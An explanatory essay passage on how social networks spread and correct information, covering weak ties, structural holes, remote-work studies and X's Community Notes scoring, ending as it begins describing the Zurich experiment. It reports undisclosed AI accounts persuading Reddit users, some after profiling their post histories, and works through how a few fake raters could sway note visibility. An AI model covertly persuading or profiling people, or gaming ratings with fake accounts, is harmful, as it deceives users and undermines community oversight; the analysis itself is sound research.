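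The greater limit is that the experiments tracked job moves, which give only indirect evidence on what news reaches people and none on whether they correct errors or grow apart politically. Job openings are also easier to check than many beliefs. An employer can soon confirm whether a vacancy exists, and few people have a motive to deny it, but a claim that a supplement lowers blood pressure can circulate for years without anybody settling it. Burt's finding that managers with ties across groups had better ideas bears a little more directly on beliefs.

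*The Role of Social Networks in Information Diffusion* (2012) describes an even more relevant experiment, on Facebook. Researchers hid certain links from some users' feeds and compared how often those users and others shared them. People were more likely to share a close friend's link than an acquaintance's, but they often shared a close friend's link even when the feed had hidden it, presumably because they had come across it elsewhere. Showing an acquaintance's link raised sharing by a larger factor, so weak ties brought links that people would otherwise have missed. Those links could be true or false, and the experiment did not distinguish between them.

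### Beliefs that need more than one messenger

Even when news reaches people, hearing it from one source may not be enough for them to believe it or act on it. In *Complex Contagions and the Weakness of Long Ties* (2007), the sociologists Damon Centola and Michael Macy distinguish simple contagions, which need only one source, from complex contagions, which need two or more. A football score can spread from a single source, but joining a risky protest takes more than one, and believing a strange story often does too.

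In a complex contagion, the number of sources matters, and hearing the same source again adds nothing. If Ruth needs to hear a story from two people, Tom can't convince her alone, however often he repeats it. If instead each telling has a 10 percent chance of convincing her, the contagion is simple, and Tom has an 88 percent chance (1 − 0.9²⁰) of convincing her in twenty tellings.

Centola and Macy worked out the consequences on a ring of people, each of whom knows the two nearest people on either side. A single tie across the ring lets a piece of news start spreading on the far side too. If a behaviour needs two sources, one tie can't spread it there, because the person at the far end has only one source. Three ties are needed. Two reach the same person, and the third reaches one of her neighbours, who then has both that tie and her as sources. A behaviour that needs *a* sources needs a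 bridge of *a*(*a* + 1)/2 ties, or 6 for three sources and 10 for four. If the new ties replace old ones between neighbours, they can also stop the behaviour from spreading locally.

A recall of Ruth's tablets is simple news, so one message from Tom is enough. Persuading her that a supplement her friends swear by is useless may be complex, in which case a lone pharmacist will fail. Granovetter's argument therefore applies better to hearing facts than to giving up errors. The need to hear from several sources also makes fake accounts effective, since fifty of them look like fifty sources. Ruth can at least be sure that her eleven friends are real people, but if they all read the same page, she may mistake one repeated claim for eleven separate opinions.

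Even so, strong ties inside a closed group don't replace contact with other groups. *Complex contagions* (2022), a review chapter, explains that strong ties cluster and so form wide bridges between neighbouring communities, but that wide bridges can also form over long distances on sites like Facebook. If several of Ruth's friends had known several pharmacists through the forum, they would have lost a wide bridge by leaving together.

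The theory also depends on how strictly people insist on a second source. When *Long ties accelerate noisy threshold-based contagions* (2018) adds some randomness to people's decisions, ties to distant groups again speed up the spread more than ties among friends of friends do. That seems more realistic for Ruth, who might sometimes take Tom's word alone.

A bridge may also work in only one direction. In *Emergent Directedness in Social Contagion*, Tschofenig and Guilbeault (2025) found in simulations that this is usual for complex contagions, even when both people in every tie have equal influence. Suppose Ruth and Anna both know Tom, Carol knows Tom's colleague Sara, and everyone needs to hear a belief from two sources before adopting it. If all twelve friends believe in the supplement, they can convert the pharmacists, because Tom hears about it from Ruth and Anna, and Sara then hears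 about it from Carol and Tom. But the pharmacists could not talk the friends out of it, because Ruth, Anna and Carol each hear from only one pharmacist. Counting the ties between the two groups would not reveal this difference. Tschofenig and Guilbeault also found that ties of moderate strength did most to spread such behaviour, which they offer as an explanation of LinkedIn's inverted U.

### How much more a close friend tells

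Strong ties have another advantage because people talk more to their close friends. *The Diversity-Bandwidth Trade-off* (Aral and Van Alstyne, 2011) gives an example of how this can outweigh the newer information that weak ties bring. Alex has two acquaintances who don't know each other. Each knows four things, all different, and tells him two of them, so he learns four. Beth has two close friends who know the same four things, and each tells her three. She learns three from the first and can expect 0.75 new things from the second, for a total of 3.75, slightly fewer than Alex. But if everyone knows twelve things instead of four, Alex still learns four, while Beth's second friend repeats less and adds 2.25, for a total of 5.25. Beth also learns more than Alex if the news changes between conversations.

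Aral and Van Alstyne tested the idea on more than 125,000 e-mails sent over ten months at an American executive recruiting firm with 14 offices. When a recruiter's contacts became one standard deviation less connected to one another, she received about 21 percent fewer messages from each but heard about a wider range of topics. The total amount of new information depended far more on how much people wrote. One standard deviation more messages per contact went with 0.35 standard deviations more new information, compared with 0.07 for more varied contacts.

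The firm's staff worked in the same business, and their knowledge was broad and changed daily. These conditions favour close ties. Ruth's friends probably do know more than Tom about local schools and who is ill. But they know only a little about blood pressure, much of it the same, and it rarely changes, so longer conversations would teach her little that is new. The e-mail data also record how new a message was, but not whether it was true. Among recruiters who already received more new information than average, a further increase went with lower revenue. Ruth may therefore lose less knowledge than the fall from a hundred health claims a week to ten suggests.

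The best tie in this account is a "thick bridge", a tie to someone in a distant group whom you talk to often. Granovetter's reasoning implies that such ties are rare, but Ruth could get close to one by adding Tom to the chat. He would still know his seven colleagues, and the friends would hear from him every week.

The study most like Ruth's move compares articles shared in private messages with articles broadcast to all of a user's contacts. In *"The Strength of Weak Ties" Varies Across Viral Channels*, Huang, Yuan and Ji (2024) followed 500,000 users of an unnamed platform for two months and measured tie strength by the number of chat groups two people shared. Weaker ties brought newer topics and sources in broadcasts, as Granovetter would expect, but not in private messages. Overall, private messages brought newer topics and sources than broadcasts did. An article opened from a private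 message was 41 percent more likely than one opened from a broadcast to come from a source that none of the reader's other contacts had supplied. Senders seem to choose private articles with the recipient in mind, often from outside their own usual reading, and recipients are more willing to open something unfamiliar from a close contact.

This is the best evidence that people who retreat into private messages need not end up with less news, but it is observational and Ruth's case differs from it. A chat of twelve works partly like a broadcast, since everybody in it gets the same article. The users also broadcast about fifteen times as many articles as they sent privately, so private messages could be fresher and still bring people less news overall. And these users could send friends unfamiliar articles because they were still finding them on the open network. Ruth's friends can do the same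 only as long as some of them keep reading the public pages she has given up.

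## What people between groups see: managers at an electronics company

Tom, the pharmacist, can tell Ruth in one message that the manufacturer has recalled her tablets, but a habit of mind is harder to pass on. Pharmacists ask patients what else they take because they know that some supplements interfere with prescriptions, and Ruth's friends may never have thought to ask. The LinkedIn experiments measured job moves, so they could not detect the loss of this kind of knowledge, but Ronald Burt's work on structural holes deals with it directly.

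Burt (2004), in *Structural Holes and Good Ideas*, argues that opinions and habits vary less within groups than between them. According to Burt (2012), in *Network Structure of Advantage*, one reason is that people who meet every day tire of explaining themselves. They invent shorthand, and after a while much of what they know makes sense only to them. Someone with contacts in two groups knows the opinions and habits of both, so she has more options to choose from. She can tell each group about difficulties it had not noticed in the other, carry a useful practice across, or combine ideas from both. People who have spent years inside one group tend to insist that their situation is different, which lets them ignore what others do.

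On this view, a good idea need not be original. Burt calls this "creativity as an import-export business", in which an idea that is ordinary in one group becomes an insight in another, as Tom's routine question would in Ruth's chat. Kwon et al. (2020), in *Network Brokerage*, trace the idea of brokerage to the sociologist Georg Simmel and to Granovetter, neither of whom used the term.

### The constraint index

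Burt measures how closed a person's circle is with an index called network constraint. For each of Ruth's contacts, he adds the share of her time that she gives that person directly to the share that reaches the person indirectly, through her other contacts. He then squares each total and adds up the squares. A high score means that most of her time goes, directly or indirectly, to the same few people.

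Suppose Ruth divides her time equally among five contacts. If none of them know each other, each gets 0.2 of her time directly and nothing indirectly, so her constraint is 5 × 0.2², or 0.20, which Burt writes as 20 points. If they all know one another and also divide their time equally, each gets 0.2 directly and another 0.2 × 0.2 through each of the other four, for a total of 0.36. Her constraint is then 5 × 0.36², or about 65 points.

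By the same arithmetic, Ruth's chat with eleven friends who all know one another scores 33. Adding Tom as a twelfth contact would lower her score to 29, but adding a friend who knew all the others would still lower it to 31. More than half of the improvement therefore comes from having one more contact. Because the index reflects both the size of a circle and its openness, a low score doesn't prove that a person has bridges.

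### Ideas for a supply chain

In 2001 Burt studied the 673 managers who ran the supply chain of one of America's largest electronics companies, some buying goods from outside vendors and others moving goods within the firm. In a web survey, he asked each of them what one thing they would change to improve the supply chain, and whom they discussed such matters with. Two senior managers from different business units scored the resulting 455 ideas from 1 to 5 for the value they could create, without knowing whose ideas they were. One said he had left some unrated because they were "too local in nature, incomprehensible, vague, or too whiny".

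The company had many structural holes. Among 89 of its most senior supply-chain people, Burt counted 514 connections. Of these, 321 were between people in the same business unit, 178 involved headquarters, and only 15 ran directly between managers in different units.

A manager with a fairly open network proposed involving supply-chain staff while the company was still writing its bids for contracts. Engineers often wrote in the one vendor they had dealt with before, and by the time the buyers saw the contract it was too late to bargain. The judges gave this idea 4.5. A manager in a much more closed circle wanted everybody to keep to the agreed processes after training, and both judges gave that idea 1. Burt rescaled the index for this study so that a person whose contacts all talk to one another scores 100. These index scores are therefore not comparable with Ruth's.

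| Constraint on the manager | Mean rating of ideas | Ideas that both judges dismissed |
|---|---|---|
| 11–45 (most open) | 2.4 | 14% |
| 46–71 | 1.7 | 37% |
| 72–100 (most closed) | 1.5 | 43% |

Ratings fell fastest at the open end of the scale, where managers first began to rely on contacts who talked to each other. Senior managers had better ideas on average, but among managers with equally open networks, rank and education made no reliable difference to the ratings. A manager's network was the best predictor Burt had, but all the factors he considered together explained only 15 percent of the variation in ratings, so it was a weak guide to the quality of any single idea.

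Managers in closed circles were also more likely to offer no idea. Sixteen people typed in their names and left the survey before answering the question. Burt suspects that people whose ideas go nowhere learn to keep quiet, which would also make it harder to correct errors. But the link between closed circles and offering no idea is his least secure result, because managers who skipped the survey named no contacts. Burt knew their networks only from colleagues who had named them, which makes their circles look smaller, and so more closed, than they really were.

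### Whom the managers told

About 31 percent of the managers who offered an idea had never discussed it with anyone. The rest tended to discuss theirs with contacts who were closely tied to their other contacts. When Burt ranked each manager's contacts by the closeness of these ties, 36 percent of the people with whom managers had discussed their ideas ranked first, 25 percent second and 13 percent third. Burt concluded that managers talked about their ideas "to display competence and to entertain familiar colleagues" more than to change the business.

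Ten months later he went back with a list of the 100 most promising ideas and asked the new head of the supply chain whether their proposers had tried to win support for them. Only 16 had. Those 16 had taken their ideas to much more distant colleagues than the other 84 had, averaging about fifth or sixth place in the ranking instead of second or third.

If one of the twelve in Ruth's chat keeps up with the forum, her friends will probably hear what she finds there, because they are the people she tells first. But little of what the friends say will reach the forum. Suppose four of them notice that the same tablets make them dizzy. They will discuss it among themselves, and the pharmacists, who might have recognised a side effect, will never hear of it.

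The gaps between groups persisted even though the company rewarded people who bridged them. Burt estimated that managers with very open networks had a 68 percent chance of a promotion or an above-average raise in the following year, compared with 28 percent for managers in fully closed circles. One programme manager told him that he discouraged his staff from looking at alternatives because they would spend two weeks on one and find that the existing method was 90 percent as good. Looking at alternatives does take time, and it takes longer on a forum full of planted praise for a supplement.

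### What one company cannot show

The survey recorded networks and ideas at the same time, so it can't show which came first. Curious managers may get to know more people and also have better ideas, in which case moving an incurious manager to the edge of his group would not improve his ideas. Burt could partly check this because the company's leadership course had graded 114 of the managers. Their grades didn't predict how the judges rated their ideas, while their networks did, but a course grade is a poor measure of curiosity. In *Social Origins of Good Ideas* (2003), an earlier draft of the study, Burt wrote of the connection between brokerage and success that "the causal link remains a mystery."

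Another problem is that the two senior managers who rated the ideas worked on questions that cut across the company's units, so they may have favored ideas that did the same. Burt doubts that this explains his result but says only an experiment could rule it out. Also, nobody checked whether the ideas worked.

The managers' situation also differs from a retreat into closed trust networks. They worked for one employer and could assume that a colleague from another unit was a real person who wasn't trying to sell them something. And a valuable suggestion about purchasing is different from a true belief. The study supports the claim that people in closed circles meet fewer options, but it is much weaker evidence about whether they hold more false beliefs.

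### The case for closure

Coleman thought that people like Ruth's friends had the advantage, mainly because people who all know one another can punish a cheat. Burt (2000) explains the reasoning in *The Network Structure of Social Capital*. Mutual acquaintances make a person's behaviour public, so her reputation affects her future dealings. She therefore behaves better, which makes it less risky to trust her. Coleman even said that "reputation cannot arise in an open structure."

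Burt's data from a large financial organisation largely support his argument. Over four years of annual reviews, colleagues made 46,231 evaluations of analysts and bankers. When a banker shared many contacts with his evaluators, his reputation in one year correlated at 0.73 with his reputation in the next. When he shared none, the correlation was 0.09, so a good or bad reputation hardly lasted from one year to the next.

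In the same data, 92 percent of bridges, meaning working relationships between people without mutual contacts, ended within their first year, compared with 53 percent of relationships between people with contacts in common. After the third year the difference nearly disappeared. If forum ties follow a similar pattern to those between bankers, Ruth's tie to Tom might survive her departure if it is several years old, but she would almost certainly lose touch with a pharmacist she met last month.

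But Coleman's rule about open structures is too strong. Strangers on eBay have reputations because the site publishes reports from people who bought from them or sold to them. An open network can therefore have some of the benefits of closure if it keeps a public record of how people behaved. Bots threaten that remedy too, because anyone who can create fifty fake patients can also create fifty fake customers who leave good reviews.

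Closure also protects people from a danger of relying on brokers. A person who is the only link between two groups can decide what each hears about the other, and Burt notes that brokers may pass on accurate, ambiguous or distorted information, whichever suits them. If Ruth's chat gets all its medical news from one member, and that member takes a commission on the supplement, the friends have no second source to check the member's claims against. They need a second link to medicine, which keeping out strangers does not provide.

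### Bandwidth and echo

Coleman assumes that news moves freely in a dense group. Burt calls this the bandwidth image of a closed network, in which more ties mean more channels, so people are better informed about one another. He contrasts it with an echo image, in which people adjust what they say to their listener. For example, when a friend has just come out of a bad relationship, nobody tells her nice stories about her former partner. Friends choose stories that fit the mood, so everyone hears the group's feelings repeated back, and the danger is what Burt calls "ignorant certainty".

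The two images lead to different predictions for a closed trust network. In the bandwidth image, if any one of Ruth's friends learns that the supplement is useless, the other eleven will know by evening, and a friend who keeps passing on false claims will get a reputation for it. In the echo image, the friend who has read the bad news may keep it to herself because three of the others are convinced the supplement works. If a friend who knows that a claim is false speaks up only half the time, Ruth's chance of hearing that it is false falls from the 10 percent estimated earlier to about 5 percent. Meanwhile, hearing people she trusts repeat the claim has made her more confident in it.

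Echo is also relevant to polarization. Burt argues that the people who tell stories about a person determine his reputation in a group. If Ruth's friends enjoy stories about greedy pharmacists, pharmacists will be known in the chat as greedy, and Tom can't respond because he isn't there.

The evidence from the bankers partly favours echo. Relationships surrounded by mutual contacts were more likely to produce good opinions and more likely to produce bad ones, as if the surrounding talk strengthened whichever opinion had taken hold. Closure made good and bad reputations equally stable. Closely tied evaluators had stable opinions of a banker even when he was outside their circle. Clusters of about five colleagues were enough for this, and Ruth's chat has more than twice as many people. But the data measure bankers only by their colleagues' opinions, so they can't show whether a stable opinion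 was an echo or was right from the start. What happens to false rumours in private chats is better evidence on that point.

A group can also combine closure inside with contacts outside. Burt describes a study by Ray Reagans and Ezra Zuckerman of 223 research units in 29 American firms. The most productive units had members who had joined the firm at widely different times, and so presumably knew different people, but who talked to one another a lot. Burt interprets Aral and Van Alstyne's study of recruiters' e-mails similarly. Recruiters in closed networks also did well if their contacts sent them varied information, and he concludes that holes in a network matter only as a sign of such variety. By that standard, the friends lose little if they join the chat and keep their other acquaintances, but a lot if the chat replaces those acquaintances.

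### When organisations lost their bridges

In March 2020 many organisations sent almost everyone home at once. Employees kept their colleagues, e-mail accounts and tasks, but no longer ran into people from other departments. Two research teams used this change to study what happens to bridges between groups.

In *The effects of remote work on collaboration among information workers*, Yang, Holtz and colleagues needed to separate the effect of working from home at Microsoft from the other disruptions of spring 2020. Some employees had worked from home before the pandemic, so any change in their behaviour had to come from other causes, such as closed schools. The team subtracted that change from the change among employees who had just left the office. According to Scimex's *How has working from home changed the workplace?*, the study covered about 61,000 employees in the United States from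 December 2019 to June 2020.

Remote work cut the share of collaboration time that employees spent with people in other groups by about a quarter, for example from 20 percent to 15. Groups formed more connections among their own members, and people both gained and dropped fewer collaborators than before. Remote work also led employees to send more e-mails and instant messages and spend less time in meetings and calls. The method assumes that the pandemic disrupted newly remote employees and those already working from home equally, which may not be quite true, since people who had worked from home for years were already set up to do so.

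Yang and colleagues found that many of these changes came as much from a person's collaborators working remotely as from the person working remotely. So Ruth could stay on the forum and still lose bridges if enough of the people she used to talk to there moved into their own chats.

The Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) stopped research on campus on 23 March 2020. Carmody, Mazzarello and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Co-location on Human Communication Networks*, followed the e-mails of 2,834 of its researchers for 18 months from December 2019. They had partly estimated counts of the messages between each pair of people, but not their contents. They counted a tie on any day when two people wrote to each other, and called it weak if the two had no contact in common, which made the tie a local bridge.

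The number of weak ties fell by 6.2 percent immediately, and the number of new ones formed each weekday fell by 38.7 percent. People kept most of their distant contacts at first but made fewer new ones. Carmody and colleagues put the total loss by July 2021 at more than 5,100 weak ties, or 1.8 per researcher. That total seems to be a sum of weekly shortfalls, in which case the researchers together had about 70 fewer weak ties on a typical day, out of roughly 900.

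The broad shape of the network hardly changed, and the team found no significant drop in the number of ties within or between research units. The team saw a difference only when it looked at which ties were bridges. In the first months, many bridges stopped being bridges because the two people gained a contact in common. Later, people let other bridges drop.

The way the change varied with distance supports the explanation that chance meetings create such ties. New weak ties became rarer between researchers in different labs less than 150 metres apart, who used to meet in corridors. They did not clearly change between people whose offices were more than 650 metres apart, presumably because those people had never met by chance. Childcare and illness are unlikely to explain this pattern, since their effects would probably not depend on the distance between offices. Within a single lab, new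 weak ties became more common, probably because people now had to write what they used to say across a desk. The team's estimate of what would have happened without the lockdown is less solid, because it relies on weekend e-mails and on only three months of data from before the campus closed.

Both studies measured communication, but neither measured the quality of what people knew, such as whether Microsoft's engineers held more mistaken beliefs in June than in January or whether MIT's researchers had worse ideas. Remote work also differs from a retreat into closed trust networks, because the employees had no choice and could still write to anyone in the company directory. Ruth has no directory of pharmacists. She used the forum both to find them and to meet them by chance, so by leaving it she probably gives up a larger share of her future acquaintances than the researchers did.

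MIT reopened its campus in September 2021, though many labs asked people to come in at most three days a week. The number of weak ties rose more sharply than at the start of the previous autumn term, and researchers again met people from nearby labs, but Carmody and colleagues found only a partial recovery in the first weeks. If someone cleared the bots from Ruth's forum and she went back, it might be a good while before she met someone else like Tom.

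## How strangers correct errors: Community Notes

On Ruth's forum, a pharmacist she didn't know could reply to a false claim about blood pressure tablets, and she could read the reply. X (formerly Twitter) has turned correction by strangers into a formal procedure called Community Notes, which began as a pilot in January 2021. Volunteers write short notes on misleading posts, usually with a link to a source, and other volunteers rate the notes. According to X, a note appears publicly on a post if enough contributors with different points of view rate it helpful. A closed trust network would struggle to copy this procedure because it seldom has many members on both sides of an argument.

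### How X scores a note

Raters choose "helpful", "somewhat helpful" or "not helpful", which count as 1, 0.5 and 0. Every hour, X fits a model to the ratings that about 1.5 million people have given to about 3 million notes. Laprevotte (2026), in *Needs More Ratings*, sets out the main equation:

predicted rating = *μ* + *i*ᵤ + *i*ₙ + *f*ᵤ × *f*ₙ

Here *μ* is a baseline for all ratings, *i*ᵤ is the rater's leniency, and *i*ₙ is the note's helpfulness. The last two terms are the viewpoints of the rater and the note. If both have the same sign, their product is positive and the model predicts a higher rating. Raters don't tell X their politics, so the model infers viewpoints from past ratings. Li and Bakker (2026) report in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* that, in practice, negative values match left-leaning raters and positive values match right-leaning ones.

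X shows a note if its helpfulness score is at least 0.40, its viewpoint score is between −0.5 and 0.5, and it passes some further checks.

Suppose a politician posts that a new law will ban Ruth's tablets. One user calls the politician a liar in note A, and another quotes the law in note B. Fifty people rate each note, 40 of them right-leaning (viewpoint 1) and 10 left-leaning (viewpoint −1). The baseline is 0.2, and all the raters are equally lenient, so *i*ᵤ is zero.

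| | Note A | Note B |
|---|---|---|
| Right-leaning raters who find it helpful | 40 of 40 | 32 of 40 |
| Left-leaning raters who find it helpful | 0 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| Average rating | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Viewpoint of the note | 0.5 | 0 |
| Helpfulness of the note | 0.3 | 0.6 |

For note A, the model must predict a rating of 1 on the right and 0 on the left, so 0.2 + *i*ₙ + *f*ₙ = 1 and 0.2 + *i*ₙ − *f*ₙ = 0. Adding the two equations gives a helpfulness of 0.3, which is too low. For note B, both sides average 0.8, so its viewpoint is 0 and its helpfulness is 0.6. X would show only note B, although the two notes have the same average rating.

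X also pulls every helpfulness score towards zero, roughly as if each note had received nine extra ratings of zero. With 50 ratings, note B's score falls to about 0.5, and X still shows it. With the same approval but fewer than 18 ratings, it would miss the threshold. The penalty helps stop a handful of early enthusiasts from getting a note shown, but it also means that one more mildly favourable rating can move a note from just above the threshold to below it.

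Laprevotte examined 529,847 waiting notes that had passed every other check in a reconstruction of the model. About a third of them would qualify if further ratings resembled the ones they already had. Of that third, 44 percent of the notes at least six months old had received no ratings from established raters after the first day. Since late 2025 X has also run a second model that can approve notes with fewer ratings.

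### What a note does to a post

Notes seem to slow the spread of false posts considerably. In the main estimate, published in PNAS in 2025, Isaac Slaughter and colleagues found that reposts fell by 46 percent after a note appeared. They could not assign notes at random, so they compared each post with a "synthetic control", a weighted mix of posts without a note that had spread in much the same way until then. This method would overstate the effect if newspapers often debunked a claim at about the time its note appeared. Yuwei Chuai and colleagues put the reduction in spread at 62 percent and found that a note roughly doubled the odds of the author deleting the post. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (2026), by Miller, Baxter and colleagues, who work on the programme for X, cites both studies.

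These percentages apply only after the note appears. According to Laprevotte, notes have historically become visible after about 80 percent of a post's engagement. If so, cutting the remaining fifth of reposts by 46 percent removes only about 9 percent of the total. In another study that Laprevotte cites, Chuai and colleagues examined the programme's staggered introduction and found only limited reductions in overall engagement with misinformation. Reposts are also an indirect measure of error correction, since a person can stop sharing a claim and still believe it.

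Most proposed notes never appear. Of the 857,256 notes written between November 2025 and August 2026, X showed 91,670, or about 11 percent. Mohammadi and Yasseri (2025), in *AI Feedback Enhances Community-Based Content Moderation through Engagement with Counterarguments*, cite their earlier finding that 13.55 percent of posts with a proposed note ever showed one, after an average of 26 hours. ISD, which researches extremism and disinformation, found a median delay of more than 15 hours. In its sample of widely shared false claims about two hurricanes in 2024, only 10 percent received a note, after 46 hours on average, by which time most people had decided whether to leave their homes.

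A low rate can reflect careful selection, since many proposed notes are poor or unnecessary. Miller and colleagues cite a review of notes about COVID-19 vaccines that found 97 percent of them entirely accurate. But careful selection does not explain why so many well-documented falsehoods go unanswered. The Straits Times' *X Community Notes ‘failed’ to flag US election falsehoods, study says* (2026) reports that NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, sampled false claims about the American midterm elections and found no note on 93.1 percent of them. Mohammadi and Yasseri cite a report by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, that found 74 percent of accurate notes on the 2024 presidential election never reached users.

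Contributors tend to rate notes from the other party as unhelpful, so X shows a note only if contributors from both sides rate it helpful. This keeps out notes that only one side supports, but it also lets each side block accurate notes it dislikes. The procedure therefore works best on errors that neither side wants to defend.

### Meta's version

Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and Threads, announced in January 2025 that it would replace its professional fact-checkers in the United States with Community Notes. Meta's *Community Notes PAO Request* (2025) explains that the company first built the system on X's published code. By September 2025, Meta had published 6 percent of the notes its users had written, according to Engadget's *Meta tests letting anyone rate Community Notes*.

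A year later Meta reported 1.4 million contributors and more than 50,000 notes, or about one note for every 28 contributors. Mündges (2026), in *Meta Brings Community Notes to LatAm Without Showing What Success Looks Like*, compares that with the 49 million pieces of content in the European Union that carried Meta's fact-checking labels in 2025. The gap is probably mainly due to how the two systems treat copies. Once a fact-checker had rejected a claim, Meta's software could label every duplicate, but volunteers must write and rate a separate note for each one. This is a serious weakness against networks of pages that automatically post the same invented story. Meta also used to reduce the reach of posts that fact-checkers had rated false, but it does not do this for posts with notes.

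*Meta says Community Notes is bigger than fact-checking* (Mantzarlis, 2026) found notes on 3.0 percent of Instagram posts that the news agency AFP had debunked since April 2025, compared with 20.5 percent on X. Meta replied that on a given day it labels twice as many posts as its American fact-checkers did, and that its programme is newer than X's. Mantzarlis's figure and Meta's can both be true, because volunteers may cover more posts than professionals while choosing different ones.

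In September 2026 Meta began testing notes in sixteen Latin American countries. The notes there are still hidden from the public, and Meta's fact-checkers continue to work. The Oversight Board, which Meta created to review its content decisions, urged it to keep the fact-checkers alongside the notes, according to The Straits Times' *Oversight board asks Meta not to replace fact-checking with Community Notes* (2026). In March the board had described a more basic problem in *Assessing Meta's Plans to Expand Community Notes*. X's model places everyone on a single line of disagreement, but many countries are divided by religion, language and caste at once, so majority groups could agree on a misleading note at a minority's expense.

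### What a retreat would take away

If the ten left-leaning raters in the example leave X for private chats, the forty who remain still all approve of note A, but the model can no longer use their ratings to separate helpfulness from viewpoint. A helpfulness of 0.8 with a viewpoint of 0 predicts their ratings perfectly, and so does a helpfulness of 0 with a viewpoint of 0.8. Because the penalty on helpfulness is five times as heavy as the one on viewpoint, the model attributes most of the approval to shared opinion, and note A's helpfulness comes out at about 0.13. Note B's is about 0.10, so X would show neither note, even if a thousand more right-leaning people approved.

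If the left stayed away for good, the model would in time separate the remaining raters by some other disagreement, perhaps between two wings of the right. X would show notes again, but those notes would have to satisfy a narrower range of people. With fewer raters, fewer notes would also reach ten ratings, which Miller and colleagues describe as the effective minimum for a note to appear. More than half of the notes still waiting for a decision already have fewer than ten.

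People who move to closed chats also put their posts out of reach of Community Notes. Meta's *Community Notes PAO* limits notes to public content, so no stranger can attach one to a claim in Ruth's chat. If a friend pasted in a screenshot of a public post before a note appeared on it, the screenshot won't show the note.

Even so, Ruth may lose little as a reader. If the thirty false claims she saw on the forum each week had received notes at X's rate, about three would have carried a correction, leaving twenty-seven without one. In the chat she sees one false claim a week, without a note, so she probably meets fewer uncorrected errors than before. Other readers lose more, especially if people who share her opinions leave faster than their opponents, because each departure then removes a rating that is hard to replace.

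### Fake raters

The formula gives some protection against bots. If forty more right-leaning accounts rated note A helpful, its helpfulness score would stay at 0.3, since that side already approves of it unanimously. An attacker does better with accounts that seem to belong to the other side. If we ignore the penalty and X's further checks, three fake left-leaning raters who approved of note A would raise its helpfulness score to 0.42 and bring its viewpoint within the limit, so X would show it. Eleven who rejected note B would lower its score to 0.39, so X would hide it.

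A small number of fake accounts is enough because there are only ten genuine raters on the left to outweigh. If many people on one side left the network, that side would become easier to impersonate. X has required contributors to have a verified phone number and an account at least six months old, and each account has to build up a suitable history of ratings. This takes time, but the wait is not much of an obstacle for software that can run a thousand plausible accounts.

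Laprevotte cites simulations in which a coordinated 5 to 20 percent of raters could suppress the notes they chose, and a study, partly by X's staff, in which well-placed accounts could fake agreement between the parties. Laprevotte tested a different rule, which publishes a note if the ratings behind it are stronger than those behind at least five notes that X has already shown. Used alongside the existing system, it would have added 35,945 notes to the 91,670 that X showed. Randomly sampled raters found the additions about as helpful as the notes that only X published. In simulated attacks, the rule cut the share of targeted notes that one established account could suppress from 24.4 percent to 5.6 percent, but raised the share that five accounts could push through from 4.0 percent to 17.7 percent.

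The best-documented real attacks on Community Notes came from people. Columbia Journalism Review describes a Telegram channel called Shadow of Ezra, with more than 160,000 subscribers, whose owner posted a baseless claim on X that Jacqueline Kennedy sought methamphetamine disguised as vitamin shots. A note refuting the claim reached "helpful" status in about three hours. The channel then asked its subscribers to rate the note unhelpful, and the note lost that status after about a day. It might have lost it anyway, but researchers found at least twenty other such appeals by this channel and another. A semi-private group can evidently use an open network's voting system without joining the discussion there.

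### Notes written by AI

Since September 2025 X has allowed AI programs to propose notes, which carry a label, but only people rate them. A program must first pass quality checks on 50 trial notes, and X then limits how many it can submit based on how people rate them. It can submit 50 a day if the share of its notes that people find helpful exceeds the share they reject by 10 percentage points, and 500 a day if the gap is 20 points.

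X's own program, the Community Writer, wrote 41 percent of the notes proposed in June 2026 and 52 percent of those shown. Another part of the program tracks the ratings and deletes notes that look likely to fail, which saves raters' time. X now shows 86 percent more notes each day than before it admitted AI writers. Of the posts with a visible note in June, 42 percent had only AI proposals and 30 percent had only human ones. Much of the AI's work therefore covers errors that no volunteer had written about.

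Li and Bakker ran their own AI note writer for three months and compared its 1,614 notes with 1,332 human notes on the same posts. Raters on the left, in the centre and on the right all rated the AI notes more favourably on average, and the gap was largest in the centre, at about ten percentage points. But 13 percent of the AI notes appeared, compared with 18 percent of the human notes, largely because the program received posts only after users had flagged them, so its notes came later and gathered fewer ratings. When Li and Bakker counted only people who had rated every note on a post, the AI notes scored slightly higher, at 0.21 against 0.18. The AI notes' advantage was larger on health and medicine, and small or absent on posts about AI-generated content.

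AI-written notes call for caution because X trains its program on what raters have found helpful, not on what is true. Helpful notes are usually true when raters on both sides check the sources, but a program could learn to write notes that look balanced and well sourced to raters who don't. The vaccine review that found 97 percent accuracy dates from 2024, before AI wrote any of the notes, so it doesn't measure how accurate AI-written notes are.

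The other concern is who supplies the corrections. DiResta (2026) points out in *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms* that X runs the six AI writers that dominate the programme. Elon Musk, who controls X, shared several of the false election claims in NewsGuard's sample. X has published the Community Writer's code and lets outsiders run rivals, and raters can reject whatever it proposes. But raters can't approve a note that nobody has written, and volunteers may write fewer notes if a program usually proposes one first. Laprevotte cites evidence that people whose first note is published are far more likely to write another.

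AI can also help human writers by disagreeing with them. Mohammadi and Yasseri asked 893 Americans to write notes, had the language model GPT-4 respond with support, counterarguments or a neutral summary, and let the writers revise. Another 1,354 people rated the original and revised notes. Writers were less likely to engage with counterarguments, but among those who engaged with the feedback, counterarguments were the most likely to improve the note. Ruth's friends could get some of this benefit by asking a chatbot in their chat to argue against them, but they wouldn't learn whether anyone on the other side accepts their answer.

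## How bots manipulate an open forum: the Reddit persuasion experiment

An attacker can use fake accounts to join an argument as well as to swing a vote on a note. Between November 2024 and March 2025, a team at the University of Zurich tried this on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum with almost 4 million users. People post an opinion there for others to argue against, and if a reply changes their view, even in part, they award its writer a "delta". The forum bans undisclosed AI, but the researchers didn't tell users or moderators about their AI accounts until they had finished.

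Their experiment is one of the few attempts on a real open network to measure the manipulation Ruth would escape by leaving her forum.

### How the accounts worked

*Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), a short draft of the results, describes the method. A program first discarded posts whose answers required knowledge of events after 2023, then randomly assigned each remaining post to one of three conditions. In the "generic" condition, the AI models saw only the post. In the "personalization" condition, another model first read the author's last 100 posts and comments and guessed their gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics. In the "community aligned" condition, the team used a model it had trained on earlier replies that won deltas.

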